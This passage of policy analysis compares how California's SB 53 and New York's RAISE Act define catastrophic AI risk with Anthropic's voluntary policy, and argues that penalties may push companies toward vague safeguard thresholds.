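Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act also define catastrophic risk in a way that companies cannot change. Anterola and colleagues report that both laws require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" for far worse events, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company keeps a separate document for its legal duties. An attack that killed 100 people would count as catastrophic under the laws but might not under the policy. However, the laws define a level of harm, and developers still choose which capabilities they think would lead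 to it.

California's fines for companies that break their own rules may encourage them to write vague thresholds, unless regulators also require precise ones. If a company promises to add safeguards when a model completes a named test three times in ten, it is clear when it has broken that promise. This is much harder to establish if the company only promises to act on "substantial" uplift.
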